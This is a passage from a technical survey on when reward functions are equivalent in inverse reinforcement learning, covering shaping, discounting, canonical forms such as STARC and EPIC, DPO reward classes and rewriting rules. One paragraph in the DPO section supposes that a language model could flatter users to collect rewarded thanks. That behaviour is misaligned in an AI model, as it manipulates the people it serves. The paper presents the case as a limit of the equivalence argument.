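Restricting the grammar in this way makes shaping less safe. In the original corridor, we could write Shaped coin as a table of rewards for button presses: 0.9, 0.8 and −1 for pressing right in cells 0, 1 and 2, and 0, −1 and −1.1 for pressing left. Coin's table has 1 for pressing right in cell 2 and 0 elsewhere. The two tables are equivalent until someone swaps the controls. After the swap, the agent with Coin's table shuttles between cells 1 and 2, earning 1 each time it presses right in cell 2. The agent with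 Shaped coin's table stays in cell 0 and presses right forever, earning 0.9 for each bump. The shaping terms no longer cancel, because the table still contains the potentials of the cells the buttons used to lead to. A shaped program is safe under new dynamics only if it computes Φ from the state the agent actually reaches.

### A new discount rate

Shaped coin's extra term, 0.9Φ(next state) − Φ(state), contains the agent's discount rate, 0.9. If the agent discounts at 0.5 instead, finishing from cell 2 gives −1, while turning back once and then finishing gives −1.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.25 × (−1) = −0.95. Turning back is slightly better, and the agent faces the same choice whenever it returns to cell 2, so it keeps turning back and never takes the coin. An agent pursuing Coin at the same discount rate walks straight to the coin.

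The step into a state s still adds 0.9Φ(s), but the next step now subtracts only 0.5Φ(s). The agent therefore gains a net 0.4 for entering cell 1 and 0.8 for cell 2, which makes moving back and forth between them worthwhile.

With this Φ, the agent turns back only if its discount rate is between about 0.16 and 0.64. A larger Φ widens that range, which is why an error of 0.01 mattered in the earlier example, where Φ was 100. Skalse and Abate prove that for any two different discount rates, a reward inferred from behavior at one can have the wrong optimal policy at the other. The only exception is an environment where the agent's actions don't affect where it goes.

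Rewards that differ only by redistribution remain equivalent when the discount rate γ changes, because the average reward for an action doesn't depend on γ. Other changes that preserve optimal behavior at one discount rate may not preserve it at another. If Coin also gives 0.05 for each bump against the left-hand wall, the agent still walks to the coin at a discount rate of 0.9, because bumping forever is worth only 0.5. At 0.98, the agent bumps the wall instead, because bumping forever is worth 2.5 and the coin is worth only 0.96.

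Behavioral research suggests that hyperbolic discounting fits humans better than a fixed discount rate does. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward t steps away has weight 1/(1 + kt) for some constant k. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate the consequences with a gym membership. Buying it gives a reward of −1, exercising then gives −16, and enjoying the benefits gives 30. Going home at either stage gives 0. With k = 1, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so it is better than going home. After the purchase, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

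Every kind of discounting except exponential can cause such reversals, so for these kinds the observer also has to decide how the agent deals with them. A *resolute* agent sticks to its first plan and exercises. A *naive* agent buys the membership and then goes home. A *sophisticated* agent foresees that it would go home, so it never buys the membership.

A second goal gives +1 for buying, −1 for exercising and 0 for enjoying the benefits. Under both goals, a naive agent values buying at 1 at the start and exercising at −1 after the purchase, so even a noisy naive agent would behave identically with either goal. But the first goal describes someone who wants to be fit and procrastinates, while the second describes someone who likes buying memberships and mildly dislikes exercise. For an exponential discounter with γ = 0.9, the best plan is to buy and exercise under the first goal, and to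 buy and go home under the second. An observer who wanted to help this person act on their long-term interests could not tell from the behavior alone which goal the person has.

Skalse and Abate prove that this happens in nearly every environment with episodes of bounded length, whenever the two discount functions give different weights to a reward one step away. They also prove that the noisy behavior of a naive or sophisticated agent determines the reward up to an adjusted form of shaping, which lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount. Unlike ordinary shaping, this form has no simple formula. The new reward has to be computed backwards from the end of the episode, and it depends on the environment's dynamics. Two goals that are equivalent for such an agent in one environment may therefore differ in another, even if the agent discounts the same way in both.

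### A new planner

Doubling the reward never changes an exact optimizer's choices, but it makes a noisy agent choose the better action more often. Skalse and Abate show that any continuous planner must be sensitive to the reward's scale, unless it ignores the reward completely. A planner is continuous if a small enough change in the reward makes only a small change in its action probabilities. If scaling never changes a continuous planner's policy, then repeatedly dividing any reward by ten leaves the policy the same while the reward approaches zero. By continuity, that policy must be the one for the zero reward. This holds for every reward, so the planner has the same policy for all of them.

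An observer should therefore merge Coin with Doubled coin only if the agent optimizes exactly, or if the observer fits the noise level separately for each goal. Very small rewards also make opposite goals hard to tell apart. With a noise parameter of 10, an agent pursuing Coin divided by 1,000 goes right in cell 2 about 50.05% of the time, and an agent that wants to avoid the coin just as weakly does so 49.75% of the time. Skalse and Abate prove that every continuous planner maps some pairs of opposite goals to nearly identical policies. They expect goals this weak to be rare and suggest excluding them by setting a minimum reward size.

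Switching between the two standard noisy planners, the Boltzmann-rational agent and the one with a bonus for randomness, doesn't break any equivalence, because both leave the same reward changes undetermined. Mistaking one planner for the other can still lead to a wrong inference. Suppose an agent with the bonus can take a reward of 1 now, or wait a step and then choose among ten actions that each give 0.9. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the reward from waiting is worth 0.81. But if the weight on randomness is 0.1, having ten options adds 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23, to the value of the next step, so after discounting the agent values waiting at about 1.02. An observer who thinks the agent is Boltzmann-rational will see it wait more than half the time and wrongly conclude that waiting is the better action.

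For a short-horizon planner, which looks only a fixed number of steps ahead, shaping matters a great deal. The extreme case is an agent that maximizes only its next reward. In the corridor, this agent behaves differently under three goals that an exact optimizer treats alike:

- Under Coin, it has no preference in cells 0 and 1, where neither move gives a reward, and goes right only in cell 2.
- Under Shaped coin, it goes right in every cell and takes the coin.
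- Under Shaped coin with Φ doubled, it reaches cell 2, where going right gives −3 and going left gives −2.2, and shuttles between cells 1 and 2 forever.

A good choice of Φ can fully compensate for a short planning horizon. Let Φ be the optimal value of each cell under Coin, which is 0.81, 0.9, 1 and 0. Going right then gives a reward of 0 in every cell, and going left gives −0.081, −0.171 or −0.19. The one-step agent now acts optimally because the next reward already accounts for future value. *Toward Computationally Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Reward Shaping* (2023) proposes using this to save computation, since inference methods have to solve a planning problem for each candidate reward, and a well-shaped version of the same reward needs less planning depth.

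Shaping also matters when an agent is limited in its ability to achieve its goals. Sorg, Singh and Lewis note in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* that the designer of such an agent can benefit from giving it a goal different from the designer's own. An observer who replaced Shaped coin with Coin because Coin looked like a simpler duplicate could therefore no longer predict a short-sighted agent.

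Observers sometimes assume a one-step planner without meaning to. Cao and colleagues point out that many maximum-entropy methods treat the probability of an action as depending only on its immediate reward. This is fine if the aim is to reproduce the behavior in the same environment. But the inferred reward is a constant times the logarithm of the action's probability, so it includes the agent's concern for the future. In the corridor, such a method would infer that the agent's goal is to press right, and swapping the controls would expose the error.

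### Watching the agent under several conditions

An observer who can change the conditions can also tell merged goals apart. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let the observer choose the dynamics of each environment and watch an exact optimizer act in it. If the reward depends only on the state the agent enters, the observer can recover it up to positive scaling and an added constant, and the number of environments needed grows only logarithmically with the required precision. The zero reward is an exception, however many environments the observer tries.

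This is consistent with the proof that shaping is safe under all dynamics, because the only shaping this grammar can express is adding a constant. Its rewards depend on the new state alone, while a shaping term depends on both the old state and the new one unless Φ is the same everywhere.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) also removes the ambiguity about scale. In its setup, a person has a fixed hidden reward for each state, and every task adds a known reward to it. Doubling the hidden reward would change how it trades off against the known one, so the hidden reward is undetermined only up to a constant added to every state. Setting the reward of one reference state to 0 fixes that constant.

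The method is a binary search. In every state except the reference state, the person can either stay forever or move to the reference state. Suppose the hidden reward of some state is 0.3 and the observer knows only that it lies between −1 and 1. With an added reward of 0, the person stays, so the hidden reward is at least 0. With −0.5 added, the person leaves, so it is at most 0.5. With −0.25 added, the person stays, so it is at least 0.25. Each task halves the range, and the observer can search all the states at once, so seven tasks determine every hidden reward to within 0.01.

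Observers can rarely choose tasks so freely. If the tasks come from elsewhere, the observer may never identify the reward, because the same uninformative task might come up every day. Amin and colleagues instead limit the number of mistakes. A learner proposes a policy for each task, and a person demonstrates the right one only if the proposal falls short by more than a tolerance ε. The learner keeps an ellipsoid of possible rewards and acts on the one at its center. Each correction rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the learner fits a smaller one around the rest. If the reward has d unknown numbers, the learner makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) mistakes, even if an adversary picks the tasks. The learner can therefore eventually stop making mistakes larger than ε without ever learning which of the remaining goals is true.

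Cao and colleagues study an agent that gets a bonus for acting randomly and whose reward depends on the state and action. Its behavior in one environment determines the reward except for one free number per state. They prove that also observing its behavior in a second environment, with different dynamics or a different discount rate, usually determines the reward up to a constant. The agent must have the same reward in both environments, and the observer must know both policies, both sets of dynamics, both discount rates and the size of the bonus. If no reward fits both policies, at least one of these assumptions is wrong.

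*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses shaping to explain how much the two environments must also differ. No potential for the first environment may change the reward in the same way as a potential for the second, unless both only add a constant. Otherwise, that change to the reward would not affect behavior in either environment.

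In the corridor, observing a noisy agent at a discount rate of 0.9 leaves three of the six rewards free. Suppose the observer also sees the agent at a rate of 0.5. A change to the rewards that leaves both policies the same must satisfy six linear equations, one for each move. The six unknowns are the potentials of cells 0, 1 and 2 at each rate. The only solution is 0 for all of them, so the two policies together determine all six rewards. Even adding a constant to every reward would be detectable, because reward stops when the episode ends, so the constant would change the agent's incentive to finish.

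For programs that refer to the next state, new dynamics expose redistribution. In the example with outcomes A and B, the average reward at even odds and the average when one outcome has probability 0.9 together determine both rewards. But new dynamics can never expose shaping that uses the actual next state, because that shaping is safe under all dynamics. To detect it, the observer needs a second discount rate. An experimenter usually can't change how much a person discounts, but can get the same effect by stopping the game at random. If a game scores each step as usual and then stops with probability 4/9, an agent with a discount rate of 0.9 acts as if the rate were 0.5.

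The amount of data the observer needs depends on how much the conditions differ. With a noise parameter of 10 and a discount rate of 0.5, an agent pursuing Coin goes right in cell 2 about 99.9% of the time, and one pursuing Shaped coin 34% of the time. If the true goal is Coin, about three recorded choices there favor it by 20 to 1, on average. At a discount rate of 0.89, the figures are 88.9% and 85.8%, and reaching the same odds takes about 730 choices. Cao and colleagues warn more generally that if the equations that separate two environments are nearly degenerate, small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the reward.

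Observing an agent with a deadline can replace observing it in a second environment. An agent with many moves left plans far ahead, but with one move left it considers only the next reward and whatever it gets at the end. Watching it at different times is therefore like watching planners with different horizons. Cao and colleagues, extending a result by Kim and colleagues, give conditions under which these observations determine the reward up to a constant. The reward must not change over time, and the observer must know the terminal reward. In a deterministic environment, it is then enough that the agent can stay in its starting state and can reach every state within d moves, and that the deadline is at least d + 1 moves away. The corridor meets these conditions with a deadline of four moves, because bumping the wall keeps the agent in cell 0.

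The method fails if the agent can't vary when it arrives. On a ring of four cells where every move goes one cell left or right, the agent alternates between even and odd cells. Suppose we add c to every reward in the even cells and subtract c/γ from every reward in the odd ones. Under any deadline, this shifts the discounted return of all paths from the same start equally, so the agent's behavior can't reveal the change.

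## Canonical forms for reward functions and tests of them

The proofs show which rewards are equivalent, but pruning a list of goal programs also requires computing which class each program belongs to. A canonicalization is a function that computes a reward's canonical form, which represents its class. Duplicates stay on the list if the function gives equivalent rewards different forms, and a distinct goal is removed if it gives inequivalent rewards the same form.

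A canonical form also saves work. Checking every pair of the 5,552 expressions up to depth 3 would take about 15.4 million comparisons. With a canonical form, a search computes one representative per expression and looks it up among those already stored.

### Subtracting the value of a fixed policy

The simplest construction comes from Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*. Choose any policy and keep it fixed. Let V(s) be its expected return from state s under the reward R. The canonical reward for action a in state s is

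c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s),

where the average runs over the possible next states S′. The result is the amount by which taking action a once, and then following the fixed policy, beats following that policy from the start.

In the corridor, let the fixed policy be "always right". Under Coin, its values in cells 0 to 3 are 0.81, 0.9, 1 and 0, so the move from cell 2 to cell 1 gets 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19. Under Shaped coin, its values are 0.81, −0.1, −1 and 0 and the reward for that move is −1.1, so the move gets −1.1 + 0.9 × (−0.1) + 1 = −0.19 again. Every move to the right gets 0 under both programs, because the fixed policy makes that move.

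The two programs match because shaping lowers V(s) by Φ(s), so the V terms cancel the shaping terms. Averaging over next states also removes successor redistribution. Dividing the canonical reward by its size, which can be the square root of the sum of squares, then removes positive scaling. A canonical reward that is 0 everywhere is left unchanged. The distance between two rewards is the distance between the resulting lists of numbers. Any measure built from these three steps (canonicalize, normalize, measure) is a STARC metric, short for standardised reward comparison.

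| Program | Canonical reward for going left in cells 0, 1, 2 | After normalizing | Distance from Coin (at most 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | −0.081, −0.171, −0.19 | −0.30, −0.64, −0.71 | 0 |
| Shaped coin | −0.081, −0.171, −0.19 | −0.30, −0.64, −0.71 | 0 |
| Doubled coin | −0.162, −0.342, −0.38 | −0.30, −0.64, −0.71 | 0 |
| Right end | −0.081, −0.171, −0.19 | −0.30, −0.64, −0.71 | 0 |
| Left penalty | −1, −1, −1 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | 0.31 |

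The calculation merges Right end with Coin because it covers only the original corridor, where the coin lies at the right-hand end. The two goals differ in the test layout, where the canonical reward for going left from cell 1 is 1 under Coin and −0.9 under Right end. The calculation can distinguish them only if it includes both layouts and the state records the coin's position as well as the agent's.

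Left penalty is 0.31 away from Coin even though an exact optimizer behaves the same under both. The STARC distance between two rewards is zero only if they rank all policies in the same order, including the bad ones. Under Coin, bumping against the wall forever and shuttling between cells 0 and 1 forever both have a return of 0, but under Left penalty their returns are −10 and about −4.7. An observer who cares only about exact optimizers in this corridor could still merge the two goals. An observer of a noisy agent with a known noise parameter should skip the normalizing step, because it merges Coin with Doubled coin and the agent behaves differently under them.

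### Representatives that do not depend on transition probabilities

Averaging over next states ties the canonical form to one set of dynamics. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, wanted a comparison that would hold under any dynamics. Their method is called EPIC, for equivalent-policy invariant comparison, and its canonical reward is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

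S and S′ are independent draws from one fixed distribution over states, and A comes from a fixed distribution over actions. Raising Φ(s) lowers both the reward for leaving s and the average of that reward by the same amount, so the change cancels when the formula subtracts the average. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between two canonical rewards over a chosen set of transitions and returns √((1 − ρ)/2). The result ranges from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones, and scaling does not affect it.

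We can apply the formula to the corridor with all four cells equally likely. The formula assumes an environment that never ends, so cell 3 counts as an ordinary cell and Coin gives 1 whenever the next cell holds the coin. A random jump from any cell lands on the coin a quarter of the time, so Coin's canonical reward is its original reward minus 0.25. For Shaped coin, the average reward for leaving is −0.075 in cell 1, 0.925 in cell 0 and 0.175 overall. The canonical reward for the step from cell 0 to cell 1 is 0.9 + 0.9 × (−0.075) − 0.925 − 0.9 × 0.175 = −0.25, the same as under Coin.

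A drawback of EPIC is that it needs a reward for jumps that can't happen, such as one from cell 0 straight to cell 3. For example, a program that gives 1 only for the step from cell 2 to cell 3 matches Coin exactly on the six possible moves, but its EPIC distance from Coin is 0.22. The reverse error, a small distance between programs that produce different behavior, is worse. Suppose one program rewards taking the coin and another penalizes it, and both also give 1,000 for the impossible jump from cell 0 to cell 3. Their EPIC distance is about 0.003, although one agent walks to the coin and the other avoids it. This small distance makes sense if the jump might become possible later, since both agents would then jump, but it is misleading in an ordinary corridor.

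Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, tried to avoid impossible transitions. Their method, DARD (dynamics-aware reward distance), uses a model of the environment to choose the next states:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)].

Here S′ follows s, and S″ follows s′. The last term still pairs states that may not be neighbors. For the step from cell 1 to cell 2, S′ is cell 0 or 2 and S″ is cell 1 or 3, so the formula again uses the reward of jumping from cell 0 to cell 3.

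DARD also isn't a canonicalization in the full sense, because Skalse, Motwani and colleagues show that its output can fall outside the input's equivalence class. With left and right equally likely, the DARD form of Coin gives 0.5 for going right in cell 2, −0.5 for going left there and 0 elsewhere. Subtracting the value of "always right" from that reward leaves −0.0405, −0.0855 and −0.595 for the three moves left. The same subtraction on Coin leaves −0.081, −0.171 and −0.19, and no scaling turns one set into the other. Equivalent rewards still get the same DARD form, so it can serve as a label for comparing goals, but storing it in place of Coin would store a different goal.

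*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) gives a representative for each shaping class that uses only possible transitions and always belongs to the class. The paper treats states as points and possible transitions as arrows between them. With equal weights, the *divergence* of a reward at a state is the total reward on the arrows out of it minus γ times the total on the arrows into it. The representative is the only reward in its class whose divergence is zero at every state, and it also has the smallest sum of squares.

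If Φ stays at 0 in the final cell, the zero-divergence version of Coin gives −0.083, −0.075 and 0.047 for going right in cells 0, 1 and 2, and −0.092, −0.102 and −0.114 for going left. In cell 0, the outgoing rewards and the discounted incoming rewards each sum to −0.175. Its squared rewards sum to 0.047, compared with 1 for Coin and 4.66 for Shaped coin.

This construction requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. Jenner and colleagues also prove that this partial knowledge usually doesn't make any further reward changes safe. If the agent can always choose between the possible next states under some dynamics compatible with those transitions, potential shaping is still the only bonus that preserves optimal policies whatever the probabilities are.

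| Method | Removes shaping | Removes successor redistribution | Removes scaling | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | yes | no | yes | A reward for every transition, possible or not |
| DARD | yes | no | yes | A transition model, and rewards for some impossible transitions |
| STARC | yes | yes | yes | Samples of next states, and the value of a fixed policy |
| Zero divergence | yes | no | no | The set of possible transitions |

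### What a small distance guarantees

Inferred rewards are rarely exactly equivalent to the true reward, so it matters how much harm a small difference can do. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues consider an agent that switches from one policy to another because the inferred reward rates the new policy at least as highly. They measure the loss under the true reward as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst possible returns. For every STARC metric, this loss is at most a constant times the distance between the two rewards, and for some pair of policies it is at least another constant times that distance. The constants depend on the environment but not on the rewards. Any measure with both guarantees must agree with the STARC metrics up to constant factors.

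Coin and Left penalty show what the guarantee covers. An agent that goes left 90% of the time in cell 0 and right everywhere else has a return of about 0.43 under Coin and −4.74 under Left penalty. If it instead walks to cell 2 and then moves between cells 1 and 2 forever, its return is 0 under Coin and −4.26 under Left penalty. A learner guided by Left penalty would count this switch as an improvement, but would lose more than half of the 0.81 available under Coin. So at a distance of 0.31, a learner can still lose a lot on the way to the optimal policy, even though the two goals share that policy.

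EPIC has a weaker bound. Gleave and colleagues prove that an agent acting optimally for reward B instead of reward A loses at most 16K‖A‖/(1 − γ) times the EPIC distance, where ‖A‖ is the size of the rewards in A. K is smaller when the sampled transitions resemble those that the two optimal policies take. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues object that ‖A‖ can be huge even when the agent has little to gain or lose. In the example with the impossible jump, the 1,000 dominates ‖A‖, so the bound permits losing all of the 0.81 at stake.

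EPIC also gives no lower bound on regret. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance can give one in every environment, because all policies do equally well where actions have no effect. STARC metrics avoid this problem because they are defined for a fixed environment. The choice between the two methods therefore depends partly on whether the observer expects the environment to change.

### Tests on learned rewards

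The earliest tests used small simulated control tasks. Gleave and colleagues trained reward models for a maze and compared each with the true reward. Models learned from reward labels and from preferences had EPIC distances of 0.036 and 0.069 from the true reward, while two models learned from demonstrations by adversarial training had distances of 0.572 and 0.776. New agents trained on the first pair had returns of about −5.5, close to the −5.2 of an agent trained on the true reward. Agents trained on the second pair had returns of −27.3 and −30.7. The first pair also outperformed the second in a maze with the wall moved, where the agents had to take a different route.

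*Mirage* is a reward designed to fool EPIC. It matches the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. With transitions sampled from random movement, its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017, lower than that of any learned model, but an agent trained on it had a return of −30.4. Random movement rarely reached the spot, and a canonical form cannot reveal a difference in places the sample leaves out. Mixing random and expert movement raised the distance to 0.397.

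Wulfe and colleagues showed that EPIC's use of impossible transitions can make it rank reward functions incorrectly in practice. In a simulated robot arm task, EPIC placed a reward trained on preferences slightly closer to the true reward than one trained on reward labels (distances of 0.165 and 0.182), although agents trained on the first earned 32.8 and agents trained on the second earned 82.3. DARD ranked the two correctly, with distances of 0.064 and 0.050. DARD is less reliable when all nearby moves have nearly the same reward, as with a robot that takes very small steps, because noise in the learned reward then hides the differences.

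The STARC tests covered many more rewards. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, and measured the correlation between each distance and the regret of optimal policies over 49,152 pairs of rewards. It was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the version of STARC that used the same normalization and distance. The choice of normalization and distance mattered even more than the canonicalization. With different norms, the correlation for EPIC's canonical form fell to 0.052.

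They then estimated a STARC distance by sampling in the robot arm environment. The estimate was 0.90 for a reward and its shaped copy, where the true distance is 0, and 1.71 for a reward and its exact opposite, where the true distance is 2. The estimate for the shaped copy is probably too high because the calculation sums absolute values, so noise can't cancel out. The rewards were still in the expected order, which is enough for ranking candidates. Removing duplicates is harder, because you can't tell from an estimate of 0.90 whether two rewards are the same.

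### When most transitions are missing

Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, studied the common case in which the observer has rewards for only a few transitions. For example, a 10 × 10 grid has 10,000 ordered pairs of cells, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 different moves. EPIC's averages then include many missing entries. In an eight-state example, differently shaped copies of one reward all had the same canonical value, as they should, when every transition was available. The standard deviation of these values rose to 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing and to 7.36 with 77% missing.

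Their alternative, SRRD (sparsity resilient reward distance), builds its averages from the transitions in the sample:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)].

S₁ contains the states that follow s′, and S₂ the nonfinal states that follow s. S₃ contains the starting states of all sampled transitions, and S₄ the states that follow them. Using only these four groups would not remove all the shaping, because their average potentials differ. The remaining terms cancel these averages using S₅ and S₆, the states that follow those in S₁ and S₂. Only the last two terms pair states that may not be neighbors, and the sample usually contains at least some of the transitions they need.

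Nyanhongo and colleagues prove upper bounds on the shaping left over when transitions are missing. If M is the largest potential and Z the largest unshaped reward, the relative error is at most M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC. The proof assumes that the sample contains nearly all transitions to natural next states. The error measure also divides by the number of terms in each formula, and SRRD has twice as many as DARD. SRRD's smaller upper bound therefore does not by itself mean that less shaping is left.

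The experiments are better evidence. In two 20 × 20 environments, the researchers sampled transitions from a reward and from a shaped copy of it, so the correct distance was 0. SRRD's average distance over 200 trials at each level of coverage approached 0 with fewer transitions than EPIC's or DARD's. When the agent could move only to adjacent cells, fewer than 10% of all transitions were available, and EPIC did almost as badly as comparing the raw rewards.

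A second experiment is closer to goal inference. The researchers computed rewards from the behavior of different agents, then used a nearest-neighbor classifier to predict which agent each reward came from. The table averages their results over seven settings, which range from grid worlds to the game StarCraft II and hospital records.

| Source of the rewards | Raw rewards | EPIC | DARD | SRRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
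| Written by hand or taken from the game | 63.9% | 65.4% | 66.1% | 70.9% |
| Inferred from behavior by three methods | 68.4% | 71.3% | 71.3% | 74.5% |

SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 combinations of setting and reward source, and more accurate than DARD in 24. In some settings, the handwritten rewards included deliberately added shaping, which favors methods that remove it. For inferred rewards, SRRD was about six percentage points more accurate than no canonicalization, so shaping explains only a modest part of why rewards inferred from the same agent look different. The comparison excluded STARC metrics because computing the value of a policy takes much longer than averaging over a sample.

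Researchers have also applied EPIC to reward programs written by language models. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a language model writes reward programs for simulated robots, the researchers train an agent on each, and the model revises the programs based on the results. Later revisions bring smaller gains, probably because most of the programs are weighted sums and the model mainly adjusts the weights. The paper cites an analysis of EPIC distances as further evidence for this explanation. Changing a single weight usually produces an inequivalent reward, so a canonical form would keep such near-duplicates apart, and only a distance can measure how close they are.

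### Choosing a representative that people can read

The zero-divergence version of Coin is six small numbers, and few readers would recognize the coin from them. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) instead choose the representative for legibility. They search over Φ for the shaped version of a reward that scores lowest on a chosen measure. One measure favors sparse rewards, using the average of |r| or of log(1 + |r|), and the other favors smooth rewards, using the change in reward from one step to the next. No single measure captures what makes a reward easy to understand, so they suggest computing several versions and letting the user choose. They keep the scale of the reward, since a plot can show any scale.

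In a 10 × 10 grid, Jenner and Gleave disguised two rewards, one for reaching a goal and one for following a diagonal path, with three kinds of shaping, including a random one. The search recovered a reward close to the original each time. Rewards learned from preferences or demonstrations in the same grid stayed noisy even after processing. They take the remaining noise to be genuine error in the learned reward, since shaping alone could not remove it. On a task where a car must climb a hill, the processed rewards were much simpler than the learned ones, especially when the simulated judge had rewarded partial progress.

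The reward function with the lowest sparsity cost is not always the easiest to read. In the corridor, Coin has one nonzero reward among six moves, with a total size of 1. The version that penalizes the three moves left by 0.081, 0.171 and 0.19 has three nonzero rewards, but their total size is only 0.442, so it scores lower on both sparsity costs. Counting the nonzero rewards would favor Coin, but a gradient-based search can't use that count. For a list of goal programs, one could avoid the conflict by using a computed canonical form to detect duplicates and keeping the shortest program in each class for people to read.

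### Reward classes for language models

Training language models on human preferences involves a simpler kind of equivalence class. A reward r(x, y) scores a response y to a prompt x. The model learns to maximize this reward minus a β-weighted penalty for drifting from a reference model. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, r(x, y) − r′(x, y) = f(x).

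Adding a function f(x) of the prompt to the reward r(x, y) changes neither the human data nor the best policy. A noisy judge's choice between two responses to the same prompt depends only on the difference between their rewards, so f(x) cancels. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(r(x, y)/β). Adding f(x) multiplies each of these products by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1.

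To choose a representative, subtract the logarithm of that normalizing sum:

r(x, y) − β log Σ π_ref(y′|x) exp(r(x, y′)/β) = β log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)].

The sum runs over all responses y′, π_ref is the reference model, and π is the best policy for r. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and β is 1. If the rewards are 2 and 1, the representative gives 0.38 and −0.62, and the best policy chooses the responses 73% and 27% of the time. Rewards of 102 and 101 give the same numbers. Rewards of 4 and 2 belong to a different class, because the best policy would choose the better response 88% of the time.

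Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every class has a representative of this form. Their method therefore fits the policy to the preference data without training a separate reward model, and the policy determines the reward's class. Equivalent rewards may still differ in how well they work in reinforcement learning. Leaving out the normalizing term doesn't change the best policy, but it can make the updates so noisy that training becomes unstable.

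The equivalence also assumes that the model has no influence over which prompts it receives. Suppose f adds 5 to the reward for every response to a message in which the user says thank you. In single exchanges, this doesn't change which response earns the most reward. In a long conversation, a model that maximizes its total reward would gain 5 each time it got the user to thank it, and might flatter the user to get more thanks. No one could detect the addition from preferences between responses to the same prompt.

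## Normal forms for program text: methods and benchmarks

Programs that compute the same function are the safest duplicates to merge, because no change of environment, discount rate or planner can make them produce different behavior. A search can often detect them from their text, without running a planner or examining the agent's behavior.

### Rewriting rules and completion

A *rewriting rule* replaces one pattern of text with another that computes the same function. Here are two rules for the grammar of `not` and `and`, where x can be any expression:

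- not not x → x
- x and not x → false

Rules like these give every program a single normal form only if rewriting always stops (*termination*) and ends with the same text whichever rule we apply first (*confluence*).

These two rules always terminate, because each one shortens the text, but they aren't confluent. For example, the second rule, with "not coin" as x, turns "not coin and not not coin" into "false". If we remove the double negation first, we get "not coin and coin", and neither rule applies to that, so this program has two normal forms.

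*Knuth–Bendix completion* repairs such gaps. Dershowitz, in *Synthesis by Completion*, describes it as a way to derive canonical rewriting systems that decide which expressions are equal under a given set of equations. The procedure looks for expressions where two rules overlap, applies each rule separately, and adds a new rule if the results differ. Here it adds "not x and x → false". Every overlap among the three rules now leads to a single text, so the procedure stops.

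Completion can also find less obvious rules. *Augmenting Rewrite Rule Sets via Knuth-Bendix Completion* (Schifferer, Ullrich and Hack, 2026) gives an example with ordinary addition, where (−−a + −a) + a can be simplified in two ways. Canceling the first two terms leaves 0 + a, which is a. Moving the brackets gives −−a + (−a + a), which simplifies to −−a. Completion therefore adds the rule −−a → a, although the starting rules cover only zeros, brackets and canceling.

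The procedure can turn an equation into a rule only if one side is simpler than the other. Neither side of "a and b = b and a" is simpler, and a rule in either direction would swap the two parts forever, so standard completion fails on such equations. A later version avoids this failure by swapping the parts only if the result comes earlier in a fixed order, such as alphabetical order. "End and coin" then becomes "coin and end" and is not swapped back. Standard completion also runs forever on some other equations, which this change does not address.

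Rules that fail for a single value can make different goals look equivalent. Suppose a game scores accuracy as hits divided by shots, and the rules include 0/x = 0 and x/x = 1. Schifferer and colleagues point out that setting x to 0 then proves that 1 = 0. A search with these rules could rewrite any score as 0 and merge all the goals, so both rules need the condition that x is not 0.

In the language that Davidson and colleagues built for household games, deleting a repeated clause is safe under `and`, but it can change the goal under `then`, which orders clauses in time. "Once the ball is in the bin, then once the ball is in the bin" requires the ball to be there in two consecutive states. Without the repeat, a single state would satisfy the goal.

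### Listing only normal forms

A synthesizer, a program that searches for other programs, can use rewriting rules to discard candidates without rewriting them. If a rule applies to a candidate, the synthesizer can drop it, because its normal form appears elsewhere in the search. It can also skip every larger program that contains the candidate, since the same rule would apply there. A search that builds large programs from smaller ones has already checked the parts, so it only has to test whether a rule applies to the newest operation.

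The rules delete double negations and repeated clauses, and put the two parts of every `and` in a fixed order. The next table shows their effect on the small grammar with the atoms "coin" and "right-hand end".

| Greatest depth | Expressions | Normal forms | Functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 74 | 15 | 10 |
| 3 | 5,552 | 119 | 14 |
| 4 | 30,830,258 | 7,130 | 16 |

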